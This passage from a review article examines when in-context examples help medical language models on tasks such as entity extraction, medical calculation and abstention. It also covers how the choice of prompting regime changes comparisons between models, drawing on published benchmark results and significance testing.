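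Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, is more favourable to examples. It calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and states that worked examples also shape how Claude reasons about similar problems. Each should give a problem, the method and the expected answer. But Anthropic prefers a general request to think thoroughly over a hand-written plan, because the model's reasoning is often better than what a person would prescribe. Anthropic's older advice also said that examples of reasoning work, but that the model may do better when left to choose its own approach.

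Some older methods no longer run on the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before difficult answers, and Anthropic warns that some models may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning. OpenAI's guide for moving to GPT-6.2 tells users to drop requests for token probabilities, which rules out option-probability scoring through OpenAI's service. The guide also tells them to remove the temperature setting, so Medprompt's vote has to rely on the model's default randomness and on shuffling the answer options.

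Anthropic gives no scores to support its advice on examples, and OpenAI's scores come from programming tasks. The closest medical evidence is Jiang and colleagues' test of GPT-5, in which one example barely helped the model and more examples made its performance worse.

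## Which medical tasks gain from examples

An example in the prompt shows a model how the people who built a test set want its items answered, but it is much less likely to contain the medical fact that the next question needs. This suggests that a model should gain more from examples when a task depends more on local convention and less on general medical knowledge.

A local convention is a rule that holds for one dataset because its designers chose it, such as BioRED's use of the label "negative correlation" for a drug and the disease it treats. General medical knowledge is what a textbook contains, such as the fact that vitamin K reverses warfarin. If examples help mainly by showing local conventions, they should help a lot with finding and labelling things in text and only a little with exam questions. They should hardly help with questions about one patient's record, because the record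 already contains the answer.

### Twelve benchmarks with zero, one and five examples

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 on twelve benchmarks, using the same one or five examples for every test item. The models date from 2023, so the scores are outdated, but the study covers an unusually wide range of tasks under the same conditions. Besides familiar test sets, it includes DDI2013, where the model labels interactions between drugs, and Cochrane PLS and PLOS, where it rewrites research for lay readers.

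The table gives GPT-4's scores. The last column is the best published result from an older, smaller model fine-tuned for the task.

| Test set | Measure | Zero-shot | One example | Five examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR, chemicals | F1 | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.950 |
| NCBI Disease | F1 | 0.583 | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.909 |
| ChemProt | macro F1 | 0.325 | 0.339 | 0.376 | 0.734 |
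| DDI2013 | macro F1 | 0.297 | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.792 |
| HoC | macro F1 | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.888 |
| LitCovid | macro F1 | 0.588 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.892 |
| MedQA, five options | accuracy | 0.716 | 0.744 | 0.765 | 0.420 |
| PubMedQA | accuracy | 0.628 | 0.710 | 0.758 | 0.734 |
| PubMed summarization | ROUGE-L | 0.242 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.432 |
| MS^2 | ROUGE-L | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.208 |
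| Cochrane PLS | ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.239 | 0.247 | 0.448 |
| PLOS | ROUGE-L | 0.225 | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.437 |

Some rows fit the hypothesis. The labels in NCBI Disease and ChemProt both depend heavily on the annotators' rules, and examples raised GPT-4's score by 5 or 6 points on each. Five examples made no difference on BC5CDR, which is scored here only on the "chemical" category.

MedQA is an exception. It is about as close to a pure test of medical knowledge as these tasks get, yet examples raised GPT-4's score by 5 points, nearly as much as on NCBI Disease. Better formatting can't explain much of this gain, since GPT-4 left only a few MedQA answers empty without examples. The gain may not carry over to later models. Nori and colleagues found that five examples lowered o1-preview's MedQA score.

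HoC is also an exception, but for the opposite reason. The fine-tuned model's 18-point lead suggests that the labels follow conventions a model can learn from training data, yet five examples did not measurably improve GPT-4's performance.

The largest gain from examples was GPT-4's 13 points on PubMedQA. People usually group PubMedQA with the exams, but its prompt includes most of the abstract, so the model needs little medical knowledge of its own. It must still decide how much evidence justifies "yes" instead of "maybe", and its threshold may differ from the annotators'. With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 scored slightly below GPT-3.5 (0.628 to 0.656), although it was 22 points ahead on MedQA. A different threshold could easily explain this. With five examples, GPT-4 moved ahead, 0.758 to 0.692.

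On this task, adding a single example lowered GPT-3.5's score from 0.656 to 0.460 and LLaMA 2's from 0.552 to 0.266. Both scores recovered with five examples. The models may have favoured the answer in that one example, as LLaMA 2 may have done on ChemProt. LLaMA 2's zero-shot score was no better than the score from always answering "yes".

The fine-tuned column allows a broader check of the hypothesis. A fine-tuned model has learned the annotators' habits from thousands of labelled items, so its lead over zero-shot GPT-4 roughly indicates how much there was to learn. On the eight tasks with fixed answers, this lead ranges from 49.5 points on DDI2013 to −29.6 on MedQA. The hypothesis predicts a clearly positive correlation between this lead and GPT-4's gain from five examples, but the correlation is about −0.15. This counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, although eight tasks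 are too few to settle the matter and the lead also includes skills unrelated to convention.

Summarizing PubMed articles with five examples in the prompt cost $84 per 100 articles and raised GPT-4's ROUGE-L score by a quarter of a point. The whole test set would have cost about $5,600. The fine-tuned model scored much higher, which suggests that the summaries follow a consistent style that a model can learn, but five long articles barely conveyed it.

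### Conventions that a few examples can't convey

One possible explanation is that convention does matter, but five examples contain too little of it. LLaMA 2 offers a way to check, because Chen and colleagues tested the same 13-billion-weight model with prompts and after fine-tuning:

| LLaMA 2 | Zero-shot | Five examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.221 | 0.485 | 0.868 |
| DDI2013 | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.622 |
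| HoC | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.696 |
| LitCovid | 0.383 | 0.331 | 0.573 |
| MedQA | 0.252 | 0.350 | 0.446 |
| PubMedQA | 0.552 | 0.600 | 0.804 |

Fine-tuning scored 24 to 52 points higher than prompting with five examples on the extraction and labelling tasks, but only 10 points higher on MedQA. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, which appears once the model has seen the whole training set. Part of the gain on HoC must come from formatting, since more than half of LLaMA 2's zero-shot replies there were unusable. Scores on the two question sets may understate what five examples can do, because the prompts were too long for the model and had to be shortened.

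Giving GPT-4 five fixed examples closed 17% of its gap to the fine-tuned model on NCBI Disease, 12% on ChemProt, 6% on DDI2013 and none on HoC. In a check of the NCBI Disease output, no prompted model found more than 512 of the 960 disease mentions with the right boundaries. A fine-tuned BioBERT, a far smaller model, found 863.

Researchers had seen the same gap with GPT-3. *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3 with small fine-tuned models, using the same 100 labelled items for both. The small models were fine-tuned on these items, while each GPT-3 prompt included up to 10 of them, chosen for their similarity to the test item. The best small model averaged an F1 of 68.2 on finding names, compared with 51.5 for GPT-3, and 47.4 on finding relations, compared with 36.0. GPT-3 had particular trouble with items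 where there was nothing to find. *A Zero-shot and Few-shot Study of Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models* (Labrak, Rouvier and Dufour, 2023) tested the effect of adding five similar examples on 13 tasks. ChatGPT's score rose from 48.9% to 56.4% on MedMCQA, an exam, and fell from 62.2 to 38.3 on HoC, a labelling task. Both changes go against the hypothesis, though each score is the best of four runs.

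### Similar examples help when the rule depends on the topic

The choice of examples can matter more than their number. On LitCovid, five fixed examples raised GPT-4's macro F1 only from 0.588 to 0.608, but Chen and colleagues got 0.706 by using the five training articles most similar to each test article. Even one similar article gave 0.650. The five similar articles closed 39% of the gap to the fine-tuned model, while the fixed examples closed 6%.

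Annotators decide case by case on questions such as whether a paper on a drug trial also counts as "mechanism", and a similar paper included as an example shows what they decided. If every prompt uses the same five papers as examples, there will often be no similar paper among them.

On PubMedQA, five similar examples did no better than five fixed ones (both scored about 0.75). This makes sense if the model mainly needs to learn how readily the annotators said "yes", because examples on any subject can show that.

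The results for finding names in text are harder to explain. On both BC5CDR and NCBI Disease, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse with one similar example than with one fixed example, and increasing the number of similar examples didn't help. Retrieved examples did help on the same two test sets in Ge and colleagues' study, but that study compared them with random examples instead of fixed ones and used longer prompts, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. For a new extraction task, it is probably worth testing both fixed and retrieved examples.

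These results suggest a narrower hypothesis, that an example helps when it contains something the model lacks and the test item requires. A rough way to write the gain is

gain = m × c × u − h

Here m is the share of items the model gets wrong because it lacks some information, c is the chance that the examples contain that information, and u is the chance that the model then uses it correctly. The last term, h, is the share of items on which the examples turn a right answer into a wrong one.

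Suppose 30% of items depend on a rule the model doesn't have, the examples contain that rule half the time, and the model then applies it four times out of five. If the examples do no harm, the gain is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 12 points. If the examples contain the rule a tenth of the time, the gain is 2.4 points. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to GPT-4's gains on LitCovid, which were 11.7 points with similar examples and 1.9 with fixed ones.

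The original hypothesis considers only the kind of information in m. A task with many conventions can still gain nothing from examples because c is tiny. A task that depends on general medical knowledge can gain a great deal if the examples contain the right knowledge, as in medical calculation.

### Medical calculation

Doctors use standard formulas and scoring rules to estimate kidney function, adjust doses and predict risk. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, worked on MedCalc-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that gives the model a patient note and asks for a number. One formula estimates the kidneys' filtration rate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood:

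rate = 175 × creatinine^(−1.154) × age^(−0.203)

The result is multiplied by 0.742 for a woman, and the benchmark's version also has a factor for Black patients. For a 60-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.2, the formula gives 45.8 if no other factor applies. A model that leaves out the 0.742 gets 61.8, which would make her kidneys look much healthier than they are. Ming and colleagues show GPT-4 omitting required coefficients in this way.

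An example that uses the same formula supplies the missing coefficient, and the model then only has to put in new numbers. The benchmark's 2024 scores for GPT-4, with written reasoning in both cases, show a large gain from one example:

| Type of calculation | Zero-shot | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | 26.3% | 51.7% |
| Physical measurements | 71.3% | 77.5% |
| Dates | 48.3% | 46.7% |
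| Dosage | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Risk scores | 27.5% | 33.8% |
| Severity scores | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Diagnosis scores | 28.3% | 53.3% |
| All questions | 37.9% | 50.9% |

The formulas are published and used worldwide, so they are general medical knowledge. The original hypothesis therefore predicts a small gain from examples, but GPT-4 gained 13 points. The narrower hypothesis fits the results better. Scores improved most on laboratory and diagnosis questions, which involve many coefficients and criteria that a model can get wrong. Date questions mostly require correct counting, which an example can't do for the model.

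Asking for reasoning raised GPT-4's score more than the example did. GPT-4 scored 20.8% with a zero-shot prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Asking for it added 17 points, and the example then added 13. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model may already have learned the coefficients, in which case an example would help less.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the gain from examples. Before Ming and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, one example raised its score from 16.4% to 27.1%. After fine-tuning, it scored 33.4% without examples, 34.6% with one and 36.8% with three. It is unclear which fine-tuned version produced these scores. The paper describes it as the one trained to write code, but its zero-shot scores are identical to those of the version trained to answer directly.

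The same team built a second test, in which the model counts how many measurements in invented intensive care records meet a condition. With one example, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B got none of the counts right, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 99.1% right. The zero scores may partly reflect a formatting problem. But the rule is in the question, and the small models probably needed to get better at counting, which one example won't teach them.

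### Choosing the terms that matter to a patient

Under the original hypothesis, the task most likely to gain from examples is identifying which terms in a medical note are most important for the patient to understand, because no textbook lists them. Patients can now read their own notes, which are full of technical terms. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons* (Jang, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), two physicians marked the terms they considered most important in 90 notes, usually between five and ten per note.

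The few-shot prompts contained two randomly chosen notes with the physicians' choices. Jang and colleagues scored the output in two ways. Lenient matching accepts any answer that contains the official term. Strict matching compares the sets of words in the answer (A) and in the official term (B):

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Under strict matching, an answer counts only if the words it shares with the official term make up more than half of the distinct words in the two combined. If the official term is "heart failure" and the model returns "congestive heart failure with reduced ejection fraction", strict matching rejects the answer because only two of the seven words are shared, although lenient matching accepts it.

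These are the F1 scores for up to ten terms per note, using the simpler of the two prompts in the study:

| Model | Lenient, zero-shot | Lenient, two examples | Strict, zero-shot | Strict, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.310 | 0.326 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.505 | 0.492 | 0.145 | 0.245 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.443 | 0.344 | 0.409 | 0.334 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.345 | 0.335 |

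With examples, GPT-5-mini's strict score rose by 10 points while its lenient score hardly changed. The examples apparently led it to return short terms instead of long phrases, but did not help it pick the terms the physicians would choose. For GPT-5.2, both changes are much smaller than the variation between parts of the dataset. DeepSeek 8B got worse on both measures.

So a task that depends almost entirely on convention gained very little from examples, except in the length of the answers. Two example notes may be too few. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B on roughly 80 notes raised its strict score from 0.345 to 0.428, which suggests that the notes do contain a pattern. The pattern may also be weak. The two physicians' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two physicians with the same instructions often choose different terms, an example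 of their choices can't help a model much with the next note.

### Questions about discharge summaries

Other tasks involve answering questions about a single patient's record. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 962 questions that clinicians might ask about hospital discharge summaries, such as whether a patient's haemoglobin improved between two dates. GPT-4o compared each answer with the official one, and medical students checked a sample of its judgements.

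The examples came from the patients whose discharge summaries were most similar to the test patient's. Some prompts showed a correct answer, some a wrong answer with its correction, and some both. Liao and colleagues found that these examples helped little or not at all, and that accuracy sometimes fell. BioMistral and Qwen2.5, for instance, did worse when the prompt included both kinds of example.

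Both versions of the hypothesis predict this. The answer is in the test patient's own record, so another patient's record can't supply it. In one of the printed errors, BioMistral correctly reports that haemoglobin went from 9.0 to 11.6 and then concludes that it did not improve. A solved example seems unlikely to have provided anything the model lacked in that case.

An example from a similar patient can also hurt performance, because the model may mix up the two records. BioMistral had little room for examples, too. It can process only about 4,000 tokens, and a long discharge summary uses up most of them.

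The result is less informative for the strongest models, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They already scored above 91% with zero-shot prompts, after a correction for GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge, so examples could raise their scores only a little.

Liao and colleagues got better results by having each model look for errors in its own answer and revise it, which raised DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model from 76.9% to 85.9%. The revision prompt included both a retrieved example and the model's diagnosis of its own error. Retrieved examples did so little without the diagnosis that the checking probably accounts for most of the improvement.

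### Learning when not to answer

Most medical tests require an answer even when a doctor would ask for more information. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) added an option to abstain to questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. They also made a second version of each question that left out its most important clue. Reviewers judged abstaining correct for 38 of 49 questions with a missing clue, but the Qwen models whose answers they reviewed abstained on only 5 of those 38.

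How much must be missing before a model should decline to answer is partly a matter of convention, so examples ought to help. The few-shot prompts contained the four most similar training questions. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the effect on abstention was negligible, and the median change across models was indeed close to zero. But some individual models changed a great deal. These are abstention rates on MedQA without chain of thought:

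| Model | Full question, zero-shot | Full question, four examples | Clue removed, zero-shot | Clue removed, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 12.5% | 48.9% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.1% | 8.9% | 21.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6% | 6.1% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.2% | 1.3% | 27.9% | 9.8% |
| phi-4 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |

A model should abstain more often when the clue is missing than when the question is complete. Adding examples widened the gap between those two rates for 14 of the 17 open models. For Qwen3-8B, it grew from 6 points to 23. By this measure, the examples helped quite a lot. The median didn't show this because some models had been abstaining too often and others too rarely.

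The models may have improved by copying how often "abstain" was the right answer in their examples, rather than by detecting that a clue was missing. When the test questions were complete, "abstain" was never the right answer in the examples. When the clue was missing, it was the right answer to about a quarter of the questions in the example pool. Using the same mixed set of examples for both kinds of question would separate the two explanations.

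The four GPT models in the study never abstained, with or without examples. But when the clue was missing and GPT-4.1 had no option to abstain, its accuracy fell from 82% to 69%. Some published GPT scores are identical for complete and incomplete questions, which looks like a copying error, so the GPT results need some caution.

The study also includes ordinary MedQA questions with no option to abstain. Four similar examples raised accuracy for 14 of 21 models and lowered it for 7, with a median gain of 1.2 points. This roughly matches what the original hypothesis predicts for an exam. But the effect varied widely between models, with Qwen3-14B gaining 16 points and Llama 3.1 8B losing 4.

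### Medical images and much longer prompts

With medical images, an example has to supply visual information. A labelled X-ray can show what the answer should look like and which name the dataset uses for a finding, but it is less clear that one or two examples can teach a model to recognise a collapsed lung. In Rieff and colleagues' image problems, two examples that experts wrote for the problem generally helped, while an unrelated example tended to hurt performance. In terms of the formula, the experts' examples made c high, while the unrelated example only added to h.

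Some developers now promote their models as resistant to unhelpful examples. In *MEDGPT-OSS*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an open model with 20 billion weights that works with both medical images and text. They report that it resists "negative transfer", a loss of performance caused by the examples, when given unfamiliar kinds of clinical examples.

How such a model was trained also affects how much it can gain from examples. Zhang and colleagues used about 7 million instruction examples, including 182,822 questions from MedMCQA and 10,178 from MedQA. A model trained on a test set's own training questions has probably already learned their format and style, so including five of those questions in a prompt would add little, even if the test questions themselves are new to the model.

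Very long prompts could help where a few examples contain too little of the convention. If a rule matters in a share r of the training items, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen examples shows it is

c = 1 − (1 − r)^k

Five randomly chosen examples have a 10% chance of including an annotation rule that comes up in 2% of abstracts, and 100 examples have an 87% chance. Even 100 examples have only about a 1% chance of including a medical fact that appears in one exam question out of 10,000. Adding many more examples should therefore help more with extraction and labelling than with exams, unless the examples are chosen for their similarity to the question.

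The model also has to find and apply the right example among all the others, which may get harder as the prompt grows. This could be why LLaMA 3, unlike GPT-4, got worse with 20 examples in Ge and colleagues' tests. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found that a larger pool of labelled items improved fine-tuned models more reliably than it improved prompted GPT-3. Only a few of those items could fit into each GPT-3 prompt, a limit that matters much less for current models.

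## How the choice of prompt changes comparisons between models

In Chen and colleagues' tests on PubMedQA, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt but lower with five examples in the prompt. Two teams could therefore each run one of these tests correctly and disagree about which model is better.

A score S(m, r) depends on both the model m and the prompting regime r, which includes the demonstrations, the wording, and the way a program extracts the answer. Changing the regime can change how models rank, because some models gain a lot from a change while others gain nothing or score lower.

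### A 13-point lead that disappeared

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. Their baseline was a common setting of HELM, a benchmarking framework from Stanford, which uses a zero-shot prompt and doesn't ask for reasoning. They compared it with four other prompting methods. These are the results on MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical calculation, for two models from early 2025:

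| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 21.0% | 34.0% | o3-mini by 13.0 |
| Zero-shot with chain of thought | 35.3% | 34.2% | Claude by 1.1 |
| Best of the methods for each model | 35.3% | 34.7% | Claude by 0.6 |

OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet was run here as a non-reasoning model and apparently had to be asked to reason. Both models got the same baseline prompt, but probably only o3-mini reasoned before answering.

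With 1,000 questions, a 13-point lead is far too large to be chance, but a 0.6-point lead is well within the margin of error, so o3-mini's clear win became a tie. Aali and colleagues report that rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when they used each model's best prompt, but some of the other changes could also be chance. Their significance test pools all models and benchmarks, so it shows that the more structured prompts raised scores overall, not that any particular ranking changed.

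Even the layout of a prompt can change how models rank. One of the four methods kept HELM's instruction and added no examples or request for reasoning, but used different software that arranged the prompt differently. With this method, GPT-4o's score on HeadQA, a set of biomedical exam questions, fell from 90.6% to 86.4%. It dropped from second place to fourth, while o3-mini rose from third to first.

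### Medical models and the models they came from

The most thorough medical study of this problem is *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024). Several teams had trained open general models further on medical text, such as PubMed articles, and reported better scores on medical questions. Jeong and colleagues tested whether the extra training caused the improvement. They paired seven medical language models with the exact general models each was built from, so the two models in each pair had the same design and size.

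They used 13 sets of questions: MedQA with four and with five options, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, and nine MMLU subjects related to medicine. For each model and test set, they chose a three-shot prompt as follows:

1. Draw ten prompt formats at random. The formats differ in headers, punctuation, spacing and the way they label the options. Add one format written by hand.
2. Draw ten sets of three demonstrations from the training part.
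3. Try all 110 combinations of format and demonstrations on up to 500 validation questions, and keep the best one.
4. Run the model on the test questions with that prompt.

For zero-shot prompts, they searched only over the formats. If a medical model's developers had recommended a full format for such questions, the team kept it and searched only over the demonstrations.

Each comparison between a medical model and another model used 10,000 new samples of test questions, drawn from the original ones with repeats allowed. Each sample gave a difference in accuracy, the medical model's minus the other model's. The medical model won if the middle 95% of these differences were all above zero, lost if they were all below zero, and tied otherwise.

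They then repeated the comparison with a deliberate flaw, giving both models the prompt that worked best for the medical model. The table shows their percentages converted to numbers of test sets, in the order wins, ties, losses for the medical model.

| Medical model | Zero-shot, own prompts | Zero-shot, medical model's prompt | Three-shot, own prompts | Three-shot, medical model's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
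| OpenBioLLM-70B | 1, 9, 3 | 3, 8, 2 | 4, 9, 0 | 5, 8, 0 |
| Meditron-70B | 0, 8, 5 | 3, 9, 1 | 0, 9, 4 | 0, 13, 0 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | 3, 7, 1 | not given | 0, 7, 4 | 6, 5, 0 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0, 6, 7 | 9, 4, 0 | 1, 8, 4 | 4, 9, 0 |
| Meditron-7B | 0, 9, 4 | 10, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 10 | 5, 3, 5 |
| BioMistral-7B | 4, 9, 0 | 4, 9, 0 | 6, 7, 0 | 0, 13, 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | 0, 2, 11 | 0, 5, 8 | 0, 1, 12 | 1, 6, 6 |

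Clinical-Camel has only 11 test sets because its developers had trained it on some MedQA questions.

When each model had its own prompt, the medical models rarely beat the general models they were paired with. Averaged over the seven pairs, they won 9.4% of the zero-shot comparisons. With three examples, they won 12.1%, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral won more often than it lost both with and without examples, and its absolute scores were fairly low. Two medical image models did no better against their general versions.

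Whether Clinical-Camel and OpenBioLLM-70B outperformed their general models depended on the number of examples in the prompt. Clinical-Camel was ahead with zero-shot prompts and behind with three examples, and the reverse was true of OpenBioLLM-70B. A paper reporting results for only one type of prompt could therefore have favored or rejected either model, depending on the type it used.

The MMLU subjects have only 100 to 310 test questions each, so a medical model could be several points better and still count as tied because the difference isn't statistically significant. The results are good evidence against a large, general benefit from the extra training, but they don't rule out a small one.

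BioMedGPT-LM lost 11 zero-shot comparisons when it was scored on its written answers. When it was scored on the probabilities it gave the answer options, it lost 1, tied 11 and won 1. Most of the losses on written answers must have come from replies that the scoring program couldn't use, so they had little to do with medicine.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to ten language models and added questions about clinical notes. With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons on notes and lost 56.7%. After the team fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions of each test set, the medical models won 53.8% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, although the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. This suggests that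 the medical training had some value, which was mostly not visible when the models were compared with prompts alone.

### One prompt tuned for one side

The medical models looked much better when both models in each pair were given the prompt that worked best for the medical one. For the six pairs with zero-shot results under both conditions, the medical models' wins rose from 5 to 29 out of 78 and their losses fell from 30 to 11, even though the models and test questions were the same. With three examples, their wins across all seven pairs rose from 11 to 21 out of 89 and their losses fell from 34 to 11.

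Clinical-Camel's three-shot result changed from no wins and four losses to six wins and no losses. Jeong and colleagues print the two formats they selected by search for one MMLU subject. Clinical-Camel's format has two asterisks on each side of the word "Question" and an equals sign after it. The format for the general model, Llama 2 70B, has three hash signs before the word and a colon after it. The instruction and the options are identical. The chosen examples may also have differed, so the punctuation may not fully explain the change, but neither should affect which model has more medical knowledge.

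When Jeong and colleagues changed the prompt and also dropped the significance test, counting any higher score as a win, the zero-shot win rate rose from 9.4% to 70.5%. Part of that rise comes from counting statistical ties as wins, so it overstates the effect of the prompt alone.

BioMistral is an odd exception. It beat its general counterpart on six test sets when each model had its own three-shot prompt, but on none when both used BioMistral's. The general model must have done better with the prompt chosen for BioMistral than with the one chosen for itself. This may be because the validation sets are small. The nine MMLU subjects have between 11 and 33 validation questions each, and with 11 questions, one lucky guess raises accuracy by nine percentage points. Choosing the best of 110 combinations on so few questions will often pick one that isn't the best.

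### The same prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

To compare models fairly, researchers commonly either give every model the same prompt or give each model the prompt that suits it best.

Giving every model the same prompt takes little effort and is easy to repeat. It requires no labelled data for tuning, and it prevents researchers from putting extra work into the prompt for a model they favour. It also matches how a person might type the same question into whichever model is available.

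Even when every model gets the same prompt, the choice of prompt can decide which model scores higher. On MedCalc-Bench, o3-mini led by 13 points with one shared prompt, and Claude led by 1 point with another. Jeong and colleagues' comparison was flawed even though both models in each pair received exactly the same text.

The second rule avoids penalizing a model for a small formatting detail, such as a colon, that lowers its score. It is also closer to how a hospital would use a model, because staff would pick one and adjust the prompt until it worked. The main problem is the time the search takes. Jeong and colleagues report 5 to 15 minutes for each trial, so if a trial is one combination, the search took 9 to 28 hours for one model on one test set. The search also needs labelled questions, and as with BioMistral, too few of them can make the choice of prompt unreliable.

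A model's best prompt is also only the best of those tried. Jeong and colleagues varied formats and examples, but their formats didn't include a request for reasoning, which made the biggest difference in Aali and colleagues' tests. And if a developer works for weeks on the prompt for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, the comparison is uneven even if each model gets the best prompt found for it.

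For someone choosing a model for a particular job, it seems better to compare models using the best prompt found for each, as long as every model gets the same prompt search with the same budget. A public ranking of many models will usually have to give them all the same prompt. The ranking would be more convincing if it used two or three quite different prompts, at least one of which lets every model reason. If the order of two models depends on the prompt, the ranking shouldn't place one above the other.

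### Picking the best of several regimes

A looser version of the second rule is to run several prompting methods on each test set and report the highest score. Google's Med-PaLM studies did this. Nori and colleagues label the scores they took from those studies "choose best" and note that each of their own GPT-4 columns used one method throughout.

The ranking of GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA changed with the prompt. GPT-4 scored 5 points below Med-PaLM 2 with an ordinary five-shot prompt and almost 4 points above it with Medprompt, though the version of GPT-4 had probably changed as well.

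Choosing a regime for each test set is reasonable if the choice uses separate validation questions. If it uses the test scores themselves, the result will be too high on average, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly the luckiest. Suppose three regimes are equally good and each score has a standard error σ. The expected excess of the highest score is about

0.85 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the regimes' scores. On a test of 100 questions with a true accuracy of 80%, σ is 4 points. The excess is then 3.4 points if the scores are unrelated and 1.7 points if ρ is 0.75. Some correlation is likely, since a hard question tends to be hard under every prompt. On MedQA, with 1,273 questions, the excess would be under one point.

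Aali and colleagues' rankings by best prompt have this weakness too, because they use each model's highest test score. Choosing the highest score can't explain a 14-point gain on MedCalc-Bench, but it could easily change the order of two models that are a point apart.

### Prompts that fit the test too well

Nori and colleagues treat the prompt as a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers choose rather than one the model learns. Like any hyperparameter, it can be overfitted to the questions used to choose it.

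The labels "zero-shot" and "few-shot" don't show whether labelled data was used to tune the prompt. In 2021, Perez, Kiela and Cho proposed the name "true few-shot learning" for tests that use no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt. Jeong and colleagues' zero-shot prompts contain no examples, but the team used up to 500 labelled questions to choose each format. They acknowledge that this might not be possible in a truly zero-shot setting, but defend it as a way to keep an unlucky choice of format from deciding the comparison.

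Two of the methods that Aali and colleagues tested also search automatically for good demonstrations. These methods put at most three demonstrations in a prompt, but drew them from training sets of up to thousands of items and compared candidate prompts on up to 100 more. The search never used the test questions. It barely improved accuracy, which averaged 66.2% across all models and benchmarks with a plain request for reasoning and 66.3% with the prompts found by the search.

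The standard protection against fitting a prompt too closely to the test questions is to hold some of them out during development. Nori and colleagues held out a random 20% of each test set while they developed Medprompt. With Medprompt, GPT-4 averaged 90.6% on the questions they had used and 91.3% on the held-out ones, and it scored higher on the held-out questions in six of the nine sets.

Those figures show no sign of overfitting, but the check is not very sensitive. A fifth of the medical genetics set is only 20 questions. The 95% margin on the difference between the two averages is about 2.6 points, by a rough calculation from the set sizes and scores, so overfitting that added a point to the seen part could have gone unnoticed. The check also can't detect whether the questions were in GPT-4's training data, because that would raise scores equally on both parts.

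### How large a difference has to be

Many of the differences between regimes in the medical literature are two or three points. For a test of n questions and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy on MedQA's 1,273 questions, this comes to 1.96 × √(0.16/1,273), or 2.2 points in either direction.

Suppose a model answers the same questions with two prompts and scores 80.0% with five examples and 77.5% with none. A paired test can compare these scores more precisely than a test that treats them as coming from separate sets of questions. The unpaired test would give a margin of error of about 3.2 points on the difference, so the 2.5-point gap could be chance. The paired test uses only the questions that the model answered correctly with exactly one of the two prompts.

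McNemar's test is the usual choice. Let b be the number of questions that the model got right only with examples, and c the number it got right only without them. Then

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. A gap of 2.5 points is 32 questions, but those 32 can arise in different ways:

| Right only with examples | Right only without | z | Significant? |
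|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 34 | 3.2 | yes |
| 216 | 184 | 1.6 | no |

Adding examples to a prompt can produce the same two accuracy scores, before and after, in different ways. The examples might change the result on only a few questions, mostly for the better. They might instead change it on 400 questions in both directions, in which case the net gain could easily be luck. Readers can't tell which happened from the two published scores alone.

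A paired test accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not in which examples are in the prompt. Li and colleagues found that changing the choice or order of examples typically moves a score by about two points, so a significant result with one five-shot prompt may not hold with another. Running several sets of examples and reporting the spread of scores would account for this variation.

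Running many tests also produces false positives. Jeong and colleagues made 89 comparisons for each regime without correcting for multiple testing. If no pair of models differed, about four or five comparisons would still appear significant, and about half of those would favor the medical model. The 8 zero-shot wins are therefore even weaker evidence that the medical models are better.

### What current medical benchmarks do

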